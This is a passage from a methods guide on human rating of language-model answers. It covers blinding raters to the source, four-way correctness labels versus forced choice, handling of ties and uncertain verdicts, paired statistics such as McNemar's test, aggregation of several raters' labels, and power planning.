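Other experiments have found less clear effects. In *People over trust AI-generated medical responses* (2024), 100 people rated medical answers randomly labelled as coming from a doctor, an AI or a doctor with AI help. The labels made little difference overall, though people trusted accurate AI answers more when the label named a doctor. In *Real World Human-LLM Interactions* (2026), Ben Shitrit, Idan and colleagues found that five physicians were equally satisfied with AI answers whether or not they knew the source, with a median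 rating of 4 out of 5 both times. But the physicians asked different questions in the two stages, and the team calculated that the study could not reliably detect differences smaller than roughly 0.3 to 0.5 points, so it would probably have missed an effect the size of the one in the British survey.

Label effects thus vary in size and direction with the label and the material. Organisers can't reliably estimate the bias and subtract it afterwards, so it is better to hide the source.

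### How raters recognise the source anyway

In *Human vs. artificial intelligence*, Krichevsky, Engeli and colleagues (2025) compared ChatGPT 3.5 with physicians on 70 questions that healthcare staff had sent to a drug information centre in Hannover. They deleted sentences in which the chatbot identified itself, labelled the answers A and B in random order, and asked three raters whether each answer contained factual errors. The raters, who also co-authored the study, reported errors in 33% to 56% of the chatbot's answers and 6% to 17% of the physicians'. When asked which answers came from the chatbot, one rater identified 69 of the 70 and the other two identified all 70.

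Length was probably one clue, since the chatbot's answers had a median of 186 words and the physicians' had 77. Krichevsky and colleagues acknowledge that the blinding failed, but that doesn't make their conclusion wrong. Two other investigators picked out the most serious mistakes, and these were real. The chatbot had described tazobactam, a drug given with an antibiotic, as a sedative, and Actrapid, an insulin, as a painkiller. The size of the gap between the chatbot and the physicians remains uncertain, because raters who knew which answer was the chatbot's may have searched it harder for errors.

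Raters may also recognise a model by its habits. *GDPval* (2025), an OpenAI test in which professionals compared work by people and by AI models, removed model names from the files. It warned that raters might still have identified some models, because OpenAI's often used em dashes, Claude often wrote in the first person and Grok sometimes called itself Grok.

Refusals can also reveal which model a rater is seeing. In the SimpleQA results, Claude 3.5 Sonnet left about 35% of the questions unanswered and GPT-4o about 1%. If a rater compared those two models and one of them declined to answer, guessing "Claude" would be right about 97% of the time. This clue is hard to hide because the rater has to see the refusal to mark it.

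A model can still be identifiable from its writing after the obvious clues are removed. In *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models* (2025), researchers trained a program to recognise which model had written a text, and it was nearly as accurate after they shuffled the words. Modarres, Tourajmehr and colleagues (2026), in *Every Model Leaves a Trace*, found that altering surface features and vocabulary made models harder to identify, but that a substantial signal remained. These results don't show how often raters recognise a model, because a program trained on thousands of examples can pick up patterns that a person would never notice. Organisers have to ask raters to find that out.

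### Asking raters to guess

The usual way to test whether raters can tell which source an answer came from is to have them guess, then compare their success rate with chance. The guesses should come after all the marking, because asking earlier encourages raters to think about sources while they work. With two systems, chance is 50%. If raters made 100 independent guesses by pure luck, their success rate would usually fall between 40% and 60%, so 57% would be weak evidence that they could tell the sources apart, while 85% would be clear evidence. Guesses by the same rater are not fully independent, so the real range is wider.

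Waiting for raters to say they recognised a model is a much weaker check, because a rater may suspect the source without mentioning it. *AI for evidence-based treatment recommendation in oncology* reports that no rater mentioned recognising a model.

Guesses about the source are also hard to interpret, because people partly infer the source from the quality. In *Beauty Is Human* (2026), readers rated poems without knowing their source, then guessed whether a human or an AI had written each one. They were right 47.3% of the time, slightly worse than chance. But they rated the poems they thought were human-written 0.89 points higher on a seven-point scale than those they thought were AI-written, even after the researchers adjusted for differences between the poems.

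This complicates the test in two ways. Raters who believe that chatbots make more mistakes may identify the chatbot correctly because they found its mistakes, so their marking shaped their guess rather than the reverse. And raters who guess no better than chance may still hold firm, mistaken beliefs about who wrote what, which could influence individual marks. To avoid the first problem, evaluators can ask a separate group to guess using only answers already known to be correct. If that group can still tell the systems apart, it must be using clues other than errors.

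Organisers can still use the results after a failed test, because a mistake about what a drug does, for example, is still a mistake even if the rater knew who had made it. They can ask raters to give evidence for each answer they mark as incorrect, and have someone else check that evidence.

### Should organisers tidy the answers?

The obvious way to keep answers from revealing their source is to make them look alike. *ChatGPT's and Claude's responses to patient questions on deep vein thrombosis* gave every answer the same formatting, including font and font size, as part of the blinding. Ben Shitrit and colleagues standardised length and language style as well as formatting.

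Changing the font is harmless, but changing the length or wording can alter what raters are supposed to evaluate. Cutting a 186-word answer to 77 words means deleting claims, some of which may be wrong. Rewriting a sentence can remove a hedge or introduce a new error. *GDPval* left style and content alone for this reason and accepted that raters might recognise some models. That made sense for its test, where the layout of a document or slide was part of the work.

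Organisers can remove more from answers in a correctness check, because bold type and bullet points rarely affect whether a claim is true. They can safely standardise fonts, remove decorative formatting and delete closing offers of further help. They should leave claims, hedges and refusals as they are, and keep citations if raters are checking whether sources support the answer. Organisers can also ask every system for a short answer in plain text. This reduces differences between answers without any editing, but the results then apply to systems given that instruction, and people may not normally use them that way.

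### A blinded protocol in practice

Aledhari and colleagues took many of these precautions. Their 47 raters each scored answers from ten models to 62 questions, for a total of 29,140 ratings. Raters saw one answer at a time beside a reference answer, without the model's name, and rated from 1 to 5 how faithfully it matched the reference. The experts who wrote the references didn't know which models the study would test, and they avoided the bullet points and headings typical of chatbots. Raters first practised on five questions and had to agree with expert ratings at least 80% of the time.

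The order of the answers followed a balanced Latin square. In a simple Latin square with three models, one rater sees the order ABC, the next BCA and the next CAB, so each model comes first, second and third equally often. In a balanced one, each model also comes directly after every other model equally often. No model then benefits from always following a weak one, and raters' tiredness late in a session affects all models alike. Order can still affect individual ratings.

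The organisers removed the models' names before the marking, but the raters may still have recognised which model wrote each answer. Each rater had already put all 62 questions to all ten models on the models' own websites and saved the replies, and the methods section describes no test of whether raters could still tell the models apart. Two models, Claude and Gemini, scored far better than the other eight. Recognition may not have affected that result, but the design can't rule it out. Having one group of people collect the answers and another group mark them would have avoided this problem.

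## Why let raters say "both correct" or "neither correct"?

A rater who checks two answers side by side has to decide whether A is correct and whether B is correct. With the four-way label in the standard protocol, the rater can record that only A is correct, only B is correct, both are correct, or neither is.

| | B is correct | B is incorrect |
|---|---|---|
| **A is correct** | Both correct | Only A correct |
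| **A is incorrect** | Only B correct | Neither correct |

Forced choice is a simpler design in which the rater must pick one of the two answers. It needs only two buttons, but it loses most of the information in this table.

### What forced choice loses

Suppose systems A and B take two tests of 200 questions each, and careful raters give these verdicts:

| | First test | Second test |
|---|---|---|
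| Both correct | 110 | 10 |
| Only A correct | 34 | 34 |
| Only B correct | 18 | 18 |
| Neither correct | 38 | 138 |
| A's accuracy | 72% | 22% |
| B's accuracy | 64% | 14% |
| A's share under forced choice | 54% | 54% |

A is right on 144 of the 200 questions in the first test and 44 of the 200 in the second, so it might be usable on the first kind of question and is clearly not usable on the second. Forced choice hides this difference because raters must pick one answer even on the 148 questions in each test where both answers are right or both are wrong. If they split those picks evenly, A gets 74 of them plus the 34 questions where only A is right, for a total of 108 out of 200 on each test.

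Assuming an even split is also optimistic, because raters who can't choose based on correctness will choose based on something else, such as length or tone. If they picked B on more than about 55% of those 148 questions, B would win both tests even though A was right more often in each. Randomizing the order of the answers offsets a preference for one position, but not a preference for B's style.

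Adding a "tie" button removes the arbitrary picks. Both tests would then show 34 wins for A, 18 for B and 148 ties, so A would still lead by 16 questions. But the two tests would still look identical, because a tie could mean either "both correct" or "neither correct". Organisers couldn't work out how often A was right, whether they left out the ties, which gives A 65% of the remaining verdicts, or counted each tie as half a win for each system, which gives A 54% again.

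Forced choice suits pairs of answers in which exactly one is correct by construction. In *Leveraging Human Feedback to Scale Educational Datasets* (2023), raters read a passage and a question with one correct and one incorrect answer, and decided which was more correct, so they didn't need a "both" or "neither" option. An evaluation of two systems can't guarantee such pairs, since nobody knows in advance which answers are right.

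Some studies that do offer a tie give it an even wider meaning. *PARIKSHA* (2024), an evaluation of language models in several languages, told raters to call two answers equal only if necessary, when they could not analyse the pair or both answers were garbage. If both answers were good, raters had to pick the better one. *Aya Model* (2024) separated "Both good" from "Both bad" and added a label for an incomprehensible prompt, but it also told raters to use ties sparingly. That advice makes sense for preferences, where even a small difference matters, but it would be wrong in a check of correctness, because both answers can be correct.

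### How often people use these options

The largest record of people using such buttons comes from Chatbot Arena, a public website where visitors write a prompt, see answers from two anonymous models and vote for A, B, a tie or "both are bad". Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) analysed about 1.8 million of these votes in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*. "Both are bad" made up 17.0% and ties 18.7%, so forced choice would have turned more than a third of the votes into preferences that the voters did not express. Because these are preference judgements, a voter can call two accurate answers bad for being dull or ignoring part of the prompt, so the 17.0% is not an error rate.

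Leaderboards usually treat a draw as a sign that two models are equally good, and move their ratings closer together. Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Drawing Conclusions from Draws*, tested that assumption on about 160,000 arena votes, of which 30% to 40% were draws. Ratings calculated without the draws predicted later votes, including draws, slightly better, by 0.5% to 3% in relative terms depending on the rating method. Leaving out the same number of votes at random did not improve predictions. The team also had GPT-4.1 rate the prompts from 3,000 votes for difficulty and objectivity. Draws were 37% more likely on the easiest prompts and 35% more likely on the most objective ones, while the gap between the two models' ratings made little difference.

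A single "draw" category combines questions that both systems get right with questions that both get wrong. Suppose two systems are equally good and their mistakes are independent. On easy questions, which each gets right 90% of the time, both are right on 81% and both are wrong on 1%, so they draw on 82%. On questions that each gets right half the time, they draw on 50%. On hard questions, which each gets right 10% of the time, they draw on 82% again, but in nearly all of those draws both are wrong. Tang and colleagues treated all draws as one category, so their data can't show whether the draws on easy prompts were mostly pairs of good answers, though they probably were.

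Raters probably also declare more ties when the two models are closely matched. In *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?*, Lee (2026) looked at pairs of models with at least 200 decisive votes on Chatbot Arena. The median pair tied in 11.4% of votes, but among pairs in which neither model won more than 60% of the decisive votes, the median was 21.1%. This may be compatible with Tang and colleagues' finding, because Lee compared whole pairs of models, which averages out the differences between prompts, whereas Tang and colleagues tried to explain single votes, where those differences are large.

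### When the raters' standard moves

Chen and colleagues mainly asked whether voters had become harder to please. Users often complain that a chatbot has got worse, but this could be because the company changed it or because they now expect more. The team therefore kept only votes comparing models that stay fixed, either dated releases or models with published weights. This left 1,260,967 votes on 2,231 pairs of models, cast from May 2023 to August 2024.

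For the same pair of models, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.71 percentage points a month. Fourteen pairs had at least 50 votes both in mid-to-late 2023 and in 2024. The share rose in all fourteen, from 15.5% to 23.3% overall. Chen and colleagues then looked for causes other than the voters:

| Possible cause | Test | Monthly rise that remained |
|---|---|---|
| Harder or different prompts | Adjust for language, topic, difficulty and conversation length | 1.57 points |
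| Harder or different prompts | Keep only easy English prompts with no follow-up | 1.30 points |
| Hidden changes to the models | Keep only dated OpenAI and Anthropic releases | 1.41 points |
| Hidden changes to the models | Keep only models whose answers stayed the same length | 1.16 points |
| Changes to the voting page | Allow for a jump at each of 56 changes to its code | 1.03 points |
| Different people voting | Compare each voter only with themselves | 1.90 points |

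The rise remained in every test. It also appeared when the same voter judged the same two models more than a month apart, and people who arrived later were harsher from their first recorded vote. The evidence for a change in the voters is therefore good but incomplete. The log identifies voters by network address, which several people can share. It contains no prompt text, so the team had to rely on labels for language and difficulty. The team also couldn't tell from the log whether voters wanted better answers or had learned to spot more flaws.

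Choices between the two answers were much steadier. In 2024, the stronger model's share of decisive votes showed no trend, while "both are bad" rose by 1.91 points a month. This is a serious argument for forced choice, because the information it discards is also the most likely to drift.

Verdicts on correctness should drift less than verdicts on quality, because the capital of Australia is still Canberra even if raters come to expect more from chatbots. But raters can still become stricter where the rules leave room for judgement, such as on whether a surname alone is enough. To compare this year's accuracy with last year's, organisers can mix some of last year's answers into the new batch and check whether raters judge them differently. Chen and colleagues tried a similar correction on 18 models. For each model, they estimated the monthly change in harshness from pairs that did not include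 that model, then subtracted it. This cut the average monthly rise from 1.40 points to 0.19.

They also suggest asking for both a forced choice and a separate verdict on whether each answer is acceptable. In a check of correctness, the four-way label already shows whether each answer is correct. Organisers who also want to know which answer people like better can ask that as another question and report the results separately.

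### When a rater cannot tell

Suppose a question asks which enzyme an obscure drug blocks, and the rater can't find out. With only four verdicts available, the rater may choose "neither correct" because nothing they found confirmed either answer. Both systems then lose credit because the rater didn't know the answer. Raters need a separate "cannot tell" option for each answer, since they may be sure about A and unsure about B.

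Faulty questions are a different problem, and raters need a separate option for them. In pilots for *The price of debiasing automatic metrics in natural language evaluation* (2018), raters judged answers to real search queries and were confused when they had to mark an answer to a query like "metatarsal what causes" as correct or incorrect. The researchers solved this by first asking whether the question made sense and the answer was at least plausible.

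People seem to choose "unsure" more often when an item is ambiguous. In *An Assessment of Human vs. Model Uncertainty in Soft-Label Learning and Calibration*, Pavlovic, Paun and Poesio (2026) showed 480 people images of digits and asked them to answer "yes", "no" or "unsure" for each digit from 0 to 9. On average, 14% of the people who saw an ordinary handwritten digit answered "unsure" at least once, compared with 42% for images that a program had made by blending two digits.

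The option can also be a way to avoid work. *Submitting surveys via a conversational interface* (2020) lists "I don't know" among the shortcuts that survey respondents take, along with random answers and abandoning the survey. Pavlovic and colleagues argue that an "unsure" option does not encourage such shortcuts, but their participants had nothing to look up. Raters who are checking facts may choose "cannot tell" because they did not search. Organisers can ask raters what they tried, and look for anyone who chooses the option far more often than others who marked the same questions.

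Some differences between raters are unrelated to effort. For *D3CODE* (2024), people from many countries judged whether texts were offensive. Those in North America and Western Europe said they did not understand about 6% of the items, compared with 2% in sub-Saharan Africa. Discarding these responses removes a larger share of judgements from some groups than from others.

Organisers also have to decide what to do with unresolved items. In *Skill-guided agentic reasoning enables longitudinal synthesis of myeloma records*, a study of cancer patients' files, two annotators answered each question independently, and either could abstain. If one abstained, a senior haematologist checked the other's response. If both abstained, the organisers left the item out.

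Leaving out items that raters could not judge is reasonable, but it can make a test look easier than it was. Suppose raters could not judge either answer on 12 of the 38 questions marked "neither correct" in the first example. A's accuracy is then 72% if all 12 of its answers were wrong and 78% if all 12 were right. Leaving the 12 questions out gives 77%, close to the top of that range. Reporting the range as well as the single figure shows how much the missing verdicts could change the result.

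### Hurried and contradictory verdicts

"Both correct" is the easiest verdict for a rater in a hurry, because most wrong answers from language models look plausible. Organisers can accidentally make this worse by requiring evidence only for answers marked incorrect, since "both correct" is then the only verdict that requires no extra work. *Annotation Sensitivity* (2023) cites several survey studies in which people gave false answers to make a questionnaire less work. Organisers can remove the incentive by asking for a source whatever the verdict, at least on a random sample of items.

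Asking about each answer separately may also help. In *When Online Survey Respondents Only Select Some That Apply*, Lau and Kennedy (2019) randomly assigned 4,581 US adults to one of two question formats. One group saw lists of misfortunes, such as losing a home to foreclosure, and ticked those that had happened to them or their families. The other group answered yes or no to each misfortune. On average, the share of people reporting a misfortune was 8 percentage points higher with the yes-or-no format. Lau and Kennedy consider the higher figures more accurate, because people have little reason to invent such events and can easily stop early when ticking items on a list.

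Lau and Kennedy's results suggest asking raters "A: correct or incorrect?" and then "B: correct or incorrect?", and letting the program combine the two answers into a four-way label. The benefit may be small, since a rater has only two answers to judge and each of Lau and Kennedy's lists had six items. A weakness of separate questions is that some people agree with whatever a question proposes. Labelling the buttons "correct" and "incorrect" instead of "yes" and "no" should reduce that.

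A rater's separate verdicts on two answers can also be inconsistent. If one answer says that Mars has two moons and the other says three, a rater who marks both as correct has made a mistake. But conflicting answers can both be correct in some cases. The revised SimpleQA accepts a range for numerical answers, so "118k" and "122k" are both correct when the reference answer is "120k". An ambiguous question can have a different correct answer for each reading.

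After every "both correct", the rater's screen can prompt the rater to say whether the two answers agree. If they don't, the rater explains why both are acceptable or changes a verdict. A similar check works for "neither correct" on yes-or-no questions. If one system answers yes and the other answers no, that verdict is suspicious unless the question rests on a false assumption.

### Pairing a system's answer with the reference answer

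The second answer in a comparison can be a reference written for the test instead of another system's output. *ASQA* (2022) used such references in some pairs of long answers. People who didn't know the source of either answer chose the better one for completeness, fluency and overall impression. A win for the model means only that its answer was fuller or read better, not that the reference is wrong.

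With the four-way label, raters comparing the two answers check the reference as well as the system. "Only the reference correct" marks an ordinary system error, while "only the model correct" marks a possible error in the test, of the kind found by auditing reference answers. Raters have to judge both answers against the facts, so the screen must not show which one is the reference. Kamalloo and colleagues also took this precaution.

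How often does such a disagreement turn out to be the reference's fault? The proportion varies enormously:

- For *Physics* (2025), a set of university problems, the organisers looked for reference answers that two models had contradicted with the same alternative. They checked 157 by working out the solution independently, and confirmed six errors, or about 4%.
- In *Large Language Model Risk of Bias Assessment for Studies in Environmental Health*, a specialist reviewed 85 ratings on which a person and a model had disagreed. The specialist sided with the person in 47% of cases and with the model in 31%, and settled on something in between in the other 22%.
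- *A comprehensive study of LLM-based argument classification* (2025) reports that 10 of o3-mini's 35 apparent errors, and 13 of GPT-4o's 31, were mistakes by the people who had labelled the data. In a few cases both the person and the model were wrong.

Part of the variation comes from the material, since a physics problem leaves less room for opinion than a rating of a study's quality, and part comes from the model's accuracy. Suppose 3% of a test's reference answers are wrong, and the model's mistakes are unrelated to them. When a model that gets 60% of the questions wrong disagrees with the reference, the model is right only about 2% of the time, compared with about half the time for a model that gets 3% wrong. A verdict of "only the model correct" therefore deserves more attention as systems improve, but it doesn't prove the reference wrong, so the reference still needs checking.

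Hiding the source of each answer also leaves raters with no earlier verdict to defer to. *Batch Size Effects on Mid‐2025 State‐of‐the‐Art Large Language Model Performance* tested models on choosing studies for a medical review. Two reviewers re-examined human decisions that a leading model had contradicted in all ten of its runs, and they overturned five of the 98 decisions to include a study. The reviewers could see both the original decision and the models' unanimous verdict, which may have influenced them.

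This method misses any wrong reference answer that the model repeats, unless the rater looks up the fact anyway and marks "neither correct".

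## How do the labels become a result?

In the first example test above, system A answered 72% of the 200 questions correctly and system B answered 64%, a lead of 8 percentage points for A. The organisers want to know whether A would also lead on other questions of the same kind, or whether these 200 happened to suit it.

### The paired difference

Both systems were right on 110 questions and both were wrong on 38, so these questions don't affect the difference between their scores. A's lead comes entirely from the other 52, called discordant items, on which exactly one system was correct. Only A was correct on 34 of them and only B on 18, so A leads by (34 − 18)/200, or 8 percentage points.

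To find the margin of error, call the number of "only A" questions b, the number of "only B" questions c, and the total n. The standard error, which measures how much the lead would typically vary from one random set of questions to another, is

√[(b + c) − (b − c)²/n] / n

The standard error here is √(52 − 1.28)/200, or about 3.6 points. A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the lead, from about 1 to 15 points. A is probably better, but the data fit a trivial advantage about as well as a very large one.

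The paired formula accounts for the fact that both systems answered the same 200 questions, and a question that is hard for one is usually hard for the other. If their successes were unrelated, they would differ on about 88 questions, but they differed on only 52. A common mistake is to treat the two accuracies as independent samples. A's 72% has a standard error of 3.2 points and B's 64% has one of 3.4, so this method gives the difference a standard error of 4.6 points and an interval from about −1 to 17, which is too wide and includes zero. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends the paired calculation whenever two systems answer the same questions, and calls the gain in precision "free".

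The gain from pairing varies. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) gives the example of HumanEval, a test of 164 programming problems. If two models each solve about half of the problems, the difference between their scores has to reach about 11 points to be statistically significant when the scores are treated as independent, and about 8 when they are paired. In the second example test, where A scored 22% and B 14%, pairing makes little difference, and the interval narrowly excludes zero even without it.

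Both tests have the same discordant items and therefore the same paired difference, so organisers should report each system's accuracy along with it.

### McNemar's test

McNemar's test checks whether the discordant items favour one system more than chance would explain. If A and B were equally accurate, each discordant item would be as likely to favour A as B. The test statistic is (b − c)²/(b + c), which here is 16²/52, or 4.92. This is above 3.84, the usual threshold for significance at the 5% level.

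The exact form of the test calculates the p-value directly instead of approximating it. Here the p-value is 3.65%, the probability that 52 tosses of a fair coin would split at least as unevenly as 34 to 18, in either direction. Two other versions are common. One subtracts 1 from the difference before squaring it, and the other, called mid-p, counts only half the probability of the observed split.

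| Method | p-value for the example |
|---|---|
| McNemar's test, standard form | 0.0265 |
| McNemar's test, subtracting 1 | 0.0375 |
| McNemar's test, exact form | 0.0365 |
| McNemar's test, mid-p form | 0.0270 |
| Treating the accuracies as independent | 0.0852 |

All four versions of McNemar's test find the lead significant, but they don't always agree. In *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*, Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013) give the example of 161 cancer patients, of whom 16 improved after a further treatment and six got worse. The standard form gives a p-value of 0.033 and the exact form 0.053. They compared the versions in 9,595 scenarios with up to 100 pairs each. A test at the 5% level should give a false alarm no more than 5% of the time. The exact form's false alarm rate rarely exceeded 3%, so it misses real differences more often than necessary. The standard form's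 rate sometimes exceeded 5%, but never 5.4%. The mid-p form's rate never exceeded 5%, and it detected real differences almost as often as the standard form, which makes it a good default. The version that subtracts 1 did as badly as the exact form, but papers such as *LLMAdBench* (2026) still use it.

A large lead can rest on very few questions. *Repairing LLM-Generated Specifications with Deterministic Diagnosis* (2026) illustrates the test with 20 problems, where one method solves eight that the other fails and fails one that the other solves. The 35-point lead comes from those nine problems. The exact p-value is 0.039, which is slightly weaker evidence than the 8-point lead in the 200-question example.

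Comparing more than two systems produces more false alarms. Four systems form six pairs, and each pair is another chance for luck to look like a real difference. Mandujano Reyes (2026), in *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation*, simulated four equally good models and found at least one "significant" difference 19% of the time. The Bonferroni correction, which divides the 0.05 threshold by the number of comparisons, reduced that rate to about 4%. With six pairs the threshold is 0.0083, so A's lead over B would no longer count as significant. In real results for six language models on 1,497 questions, five of the 15 pairs differed significantly before the correction and three after it.

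### Combining several raters' labels

So far each question has had one label. Suppose three raters mark a question, and one says "both correct", one "only A correct" and one "only B correct". None of the four labels has a majority. But two raters accepted A's answer and two accepted B's, so if the organisers take a separate vote on each answer, the result is "both correct".

Voting on each answer separately never overturns a majority for a four-way label, because raters who give a pair of answers the same label also agree on each answer. It only settles questions that would otherwise have no result. Suppose each rater judges each answer correctly 90% of the time, and their mistakes are unrelated. Three raters then give three different labels on about 5% of questions, and separate votes produce the right label for about four-fifths of those. Leaving these questions out instead would remove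 some of the most disputed questions from the test.

In this example, the combined label is still that both answers are right, even though two of the three raters each thought one answer was wrong. If the answers conflict, they usually can't both be right. Organisers can have a program flag questions where the raters gave three different labels, and send those with conflicting answers to adjudication, where another rater reviews the evidence and decides.

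A plain majority vote also gives a careless rater's label the same weight as a careful rater's. If one rater is right 95% of the time and two others are each right 60% of the time, the vote follows the two whenever they both disagree with the first. Yet the first rater is right in about 89% of those cases, assuming that correct and incorrect answers are equally common and the raters' mistakes are unrelated.

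The difficulty is finding out how accurate each rater is when nobody knows the right verdicts. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, solved this problem for medical records, in which several observers had noted the same facts about a patient. *DAiSEE* (2016), a collection of videos labelled by many people, describes the calculation in steps:

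1. Estimate the correct label for each item from everyone's labels, for example by majority vote.
2. Work out how often each rater departs from those estimates.
3. Estimate the correct labels again, giving more weight to raters with lower error rates.
4. Repeat the second and third steps until the results settle.

The method estimates a separate error rate for each kind of mistake. It can show, for example, that a rater hardly ever rejects a correct answer but accepts a third of the wrong ones, so "incorrect" from this rater is stronger evidence than "correct". *Learning from Crowds with Unsupervised Item Response Models* (2026) compares later methods that also estimate each item's difficulty or try to identify raters who answer at random.

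How much Dawid and Skene's method improves on a majority vote depends on the raters. *Machine Learning for Coding Retail Product Names to Consumer-Price Categories* (2026) simulated 12 raters, of whom five were good, five mediocre and two no better than chance. The method recovered the true label 6 to 7 percentage points more often than a majority vote. Without the two worst raters, its advantage fell to about 3 points. In another simulation, *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (2026) found that a majority vote was close to the best possible when all the judges were good.

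In both simulations the raters made their mistakes independently, as the method assumes. But real raters may all accept the same plausible error. If two raters repeatedly accept wrong answers that a third has looked up and rejected, the method may treat the third rater as unreliable. *Minimax Optimal Convergence Rates for Estimating Ground Truth from Crowdsourced Labels* (2013) notes that Dawid and Skene's method is sensitive to wrong assumptions of this sort and that majority voting is robust to them. For a small team of competent raters, separate votes and adjudication are probably better. Weighting is more useful with a large pool of raters of mixed quality, each of whom has marked many questions.

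### More questions or more raters?

Three raters who each mark the same 200 questions produce 600 labels, but the test still has 200 questions. If an analyst counted the 600 labels as separate questions, with the same proportions as before, the interval for A's lead would shrink to between 4 and 12 points. That interval would be too narrow, because the labels on one question are not independent. The raters are judging the same two answers, and if they always agreed, the second and third labels would add no information.

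If k raters label every question and the correlation between their labels is ρ, a standard formula gives the variance of the result (the square of its standard error) as (1 + (k − 1)ρ)/k times what it would be with one rater. *Why LLMs Give In* (2026) used this formula to plan a check by two raters, with an assumed correlation of 0.5, which gives 0.75. The second rater doubles the work and reduces the variance by a quarter, while using one rater on twice as many questions would also double the work but halve the variance.

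The same reasoning applies to systems that give a different answer each time. In an example from Miller, where questions range evenly from impossible to trivial, collecting two answers to each question cuts the variance by a third. Human raters also have to mark every extra answer, so the same effort reduces the variance more if it goes into new questions.

New questions reduce the uncertainty in a score less if they are related. DROP, a reading test, has 9,622 questions about 588 passages, and a system that misunderstands a passage may get several of its questions wrong. When Miller allowed for this, the standard error of a real model's score tripled. Organisers who write ten questions about each of 20 articles should therefore treat the 20 articles, rather than the 200 questions, as independent samples when they calculate the standard error.

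Extra raters are still worth having because they correct mistakes. If one person who misunderstands the rules marks a thousand questions, the result will be precise but wrong. A compromise that saves work is to have two raters mark every question and a third mark only those on which the first two disagree, as Kamalloo and colleagues did.

Raters' habits add another kind of uncertainty, because a strict rater is strict on every question. In *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of these habits using 350 conversations that the same 123 people had rated for safety. They simulated comparisons between two models by resampling the ratings. When they drew new raters for each conversation, so that no one's habits carried over, a comparison based on 5,000 ratings had a p-value of 0.019. When they kept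 the same raters for all the conversations, the p-value rose to 0.045. In a collection of social media comments, where the same people had rated each batch of 20, the number of ratings needed to find a significant difference in accuracy rose from 500 to 2,500 when raters' habits carried over.

Pandita and colleagues recommend collecting more ratings per item. This advice suits judgements of safety or offensiveness, where researchers also want to measure the spread of opinion, but it is less persuasive for facts. Even in their study, one rating per comment was the most efficient choice for comparing accuracy on the social media data. Showing both answers to the same rater also partly protects the comparison from differences in raters' strictness, since a strict rater is likely to be strict with both systems. Organisers can estimate the remaining uncertainty by resampling both questions and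 raters, recalculating A's lead each time, and reporting the range that contains the middle 95% of the results.

### How many questions are enough?

If A's true lead is 8 points and the systems differ on 26% of questions, a test of 200 questions has only about a 61% chance of finding a significant difference. This chance is called the test's power. Raising it to 80%, a common target, takes about 310 questions. In Miller's example, detecting a 3-point difference with 80% power takes 969 questions, but that figure is for scores that can take any value between 0 and 1. With right-or-wrong marks and systems that differ on 26% of questions, detecting the same difference takes about 2,260.

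Lee studied the problem for preference judgements in January 2026. His formula covers only decisive votes, which favour one model. Reaching 90% power takes about 2.63/δ² of these votes, where δ is the distance between the better model's share of them and one half. Halving δ quadruples the number of votes needed. The formula also works for discordant questions, but raters have to mark every question to find them. The last column below assumes that 26% of questions are discordant, as in the example.

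| A's share of discordant items | A's lead in accuracy | Discordant items needed | Questions needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65% (the example) | 8 points | 111 | About 430 |
| 60% | 5.2 points | 263 | About 1,000 |
| 56% | 3.1 points | 731 | About 2,800 |
| 55% | 2.6 points | 1,052 | About 4,000 |

Close contests are common. In six of the 34 Chatbot Arena pairs that Lee studied, the winner took no more than 60% of the votes, and a typical pair among those six needed about 500 votes to show a significant difference. On a similar site for code, where voters could run the programs, 41% of pairs were that close. Lee concludes that a study that finds no significant difference has usually collected too few judgements, and that its result shouldn't be taken as evidence that the models are equally good. The interval shows whether a large difference is still possible. For a measured difference of 1 point,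 an interval from −1 to 3 rules one out, but an interval from −6 to 8 doesn't.

Lee discards ties and describes this as the best case for detecting a difference. When he instead counted each tie as half a vote for each model, the margins in close contests shrank and the number of judgements needed rose by about 60%. That increase seems to come from applying a formula for whole votes to half votes, which vary less. In the 200-question example, counting half votes reduces A's share from 65% to 54%, and the whole-vote formula then gives 1,644 as the number of questions needed. With the correct variance, the number is about 416, nearly the same as before. Ties therefore don't weaken the comparison if the analyst uses the paired formula.

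To plan a study, Lee suggests first collecting 30 to 100 decisive votes to estimate δ. In his example, a model wins 56% of 50 votes, which implies that the study needs 731 votes. But the 95% interval around that 56% runs from about 42% to 70%, so the pilot can't show which model is ahead. In a correctness check, finding 50 discordant items would also take about 190 questions. It is more practical to decide what difference would matter, such as 5 points, and use a small pilot only to estimate how often the systems differ. Without a pilot, researchers can use Wang's rule of thumb that the standard error of a paired difference is usually close to that of a single system's score. Using A's score, the rule gives 3.2 points, compared with the actual 3.6.

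Organisers can also save work when two systems give identical answers, because the rater needs to mark the answer only once and it can't affect the difference between the systems. Focusing on the types of question that best separate two models is less promising. When Lee tried this on existing votes, it gave no benefit on Chatbot Arena and raised average statistical power from 6.7% to 8.1% on a smaller, curated test.

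### What to decide before seeing the labels

Small decisions can change the result. Suppose the organisers of the example test notice afterwards that B often gave only the year of an event, and they decide to accept that. If three "only A" questions become "both correct", A's lead falls from 8 points to 6.5 and the p-value rises to 0.063. Either rule is defensible, but a team that knows which one favours its own system can't choose between them impartially. The organisers should therefore write down in advance:

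- which questions the test will use, how many, and how many answers each system gives
- the rules for a correct answer, including dates, extra claims and refusals
- how many raters mark each question, how their labels combine, and who settles disagreements
- what happens to "cannot tell" verdicts and faulty questions
- the grounds for discarding a rater's work
- the main comparison, the test, and any correction for multiple comparisons

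Adding questions only until the result looks good makes a false winner more likely. If organisers run a test at five evenly spaced points and stop the first time the p-value is below 0.05, they will declare a winner between two equally good systems about 14% of the time.

Calculating power in advance shows whether the study is worth running. *JUDGEBERT* (2025), a study of simplified legal texts with five expert raters, reported a power of 0.33 on a standard form that asks for this figure, which means a study would miss a real difference of the expected size two times out of three. For designs too complex for a formula, organisers can simulate the whole study many times with invented labels. *A Dual Evaluation for Music Transcription* (2026) did this to plan a listening test, found that the test needed at least 80 participants, and recruited 106.

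## Do raters favour an answer because of where it appears?

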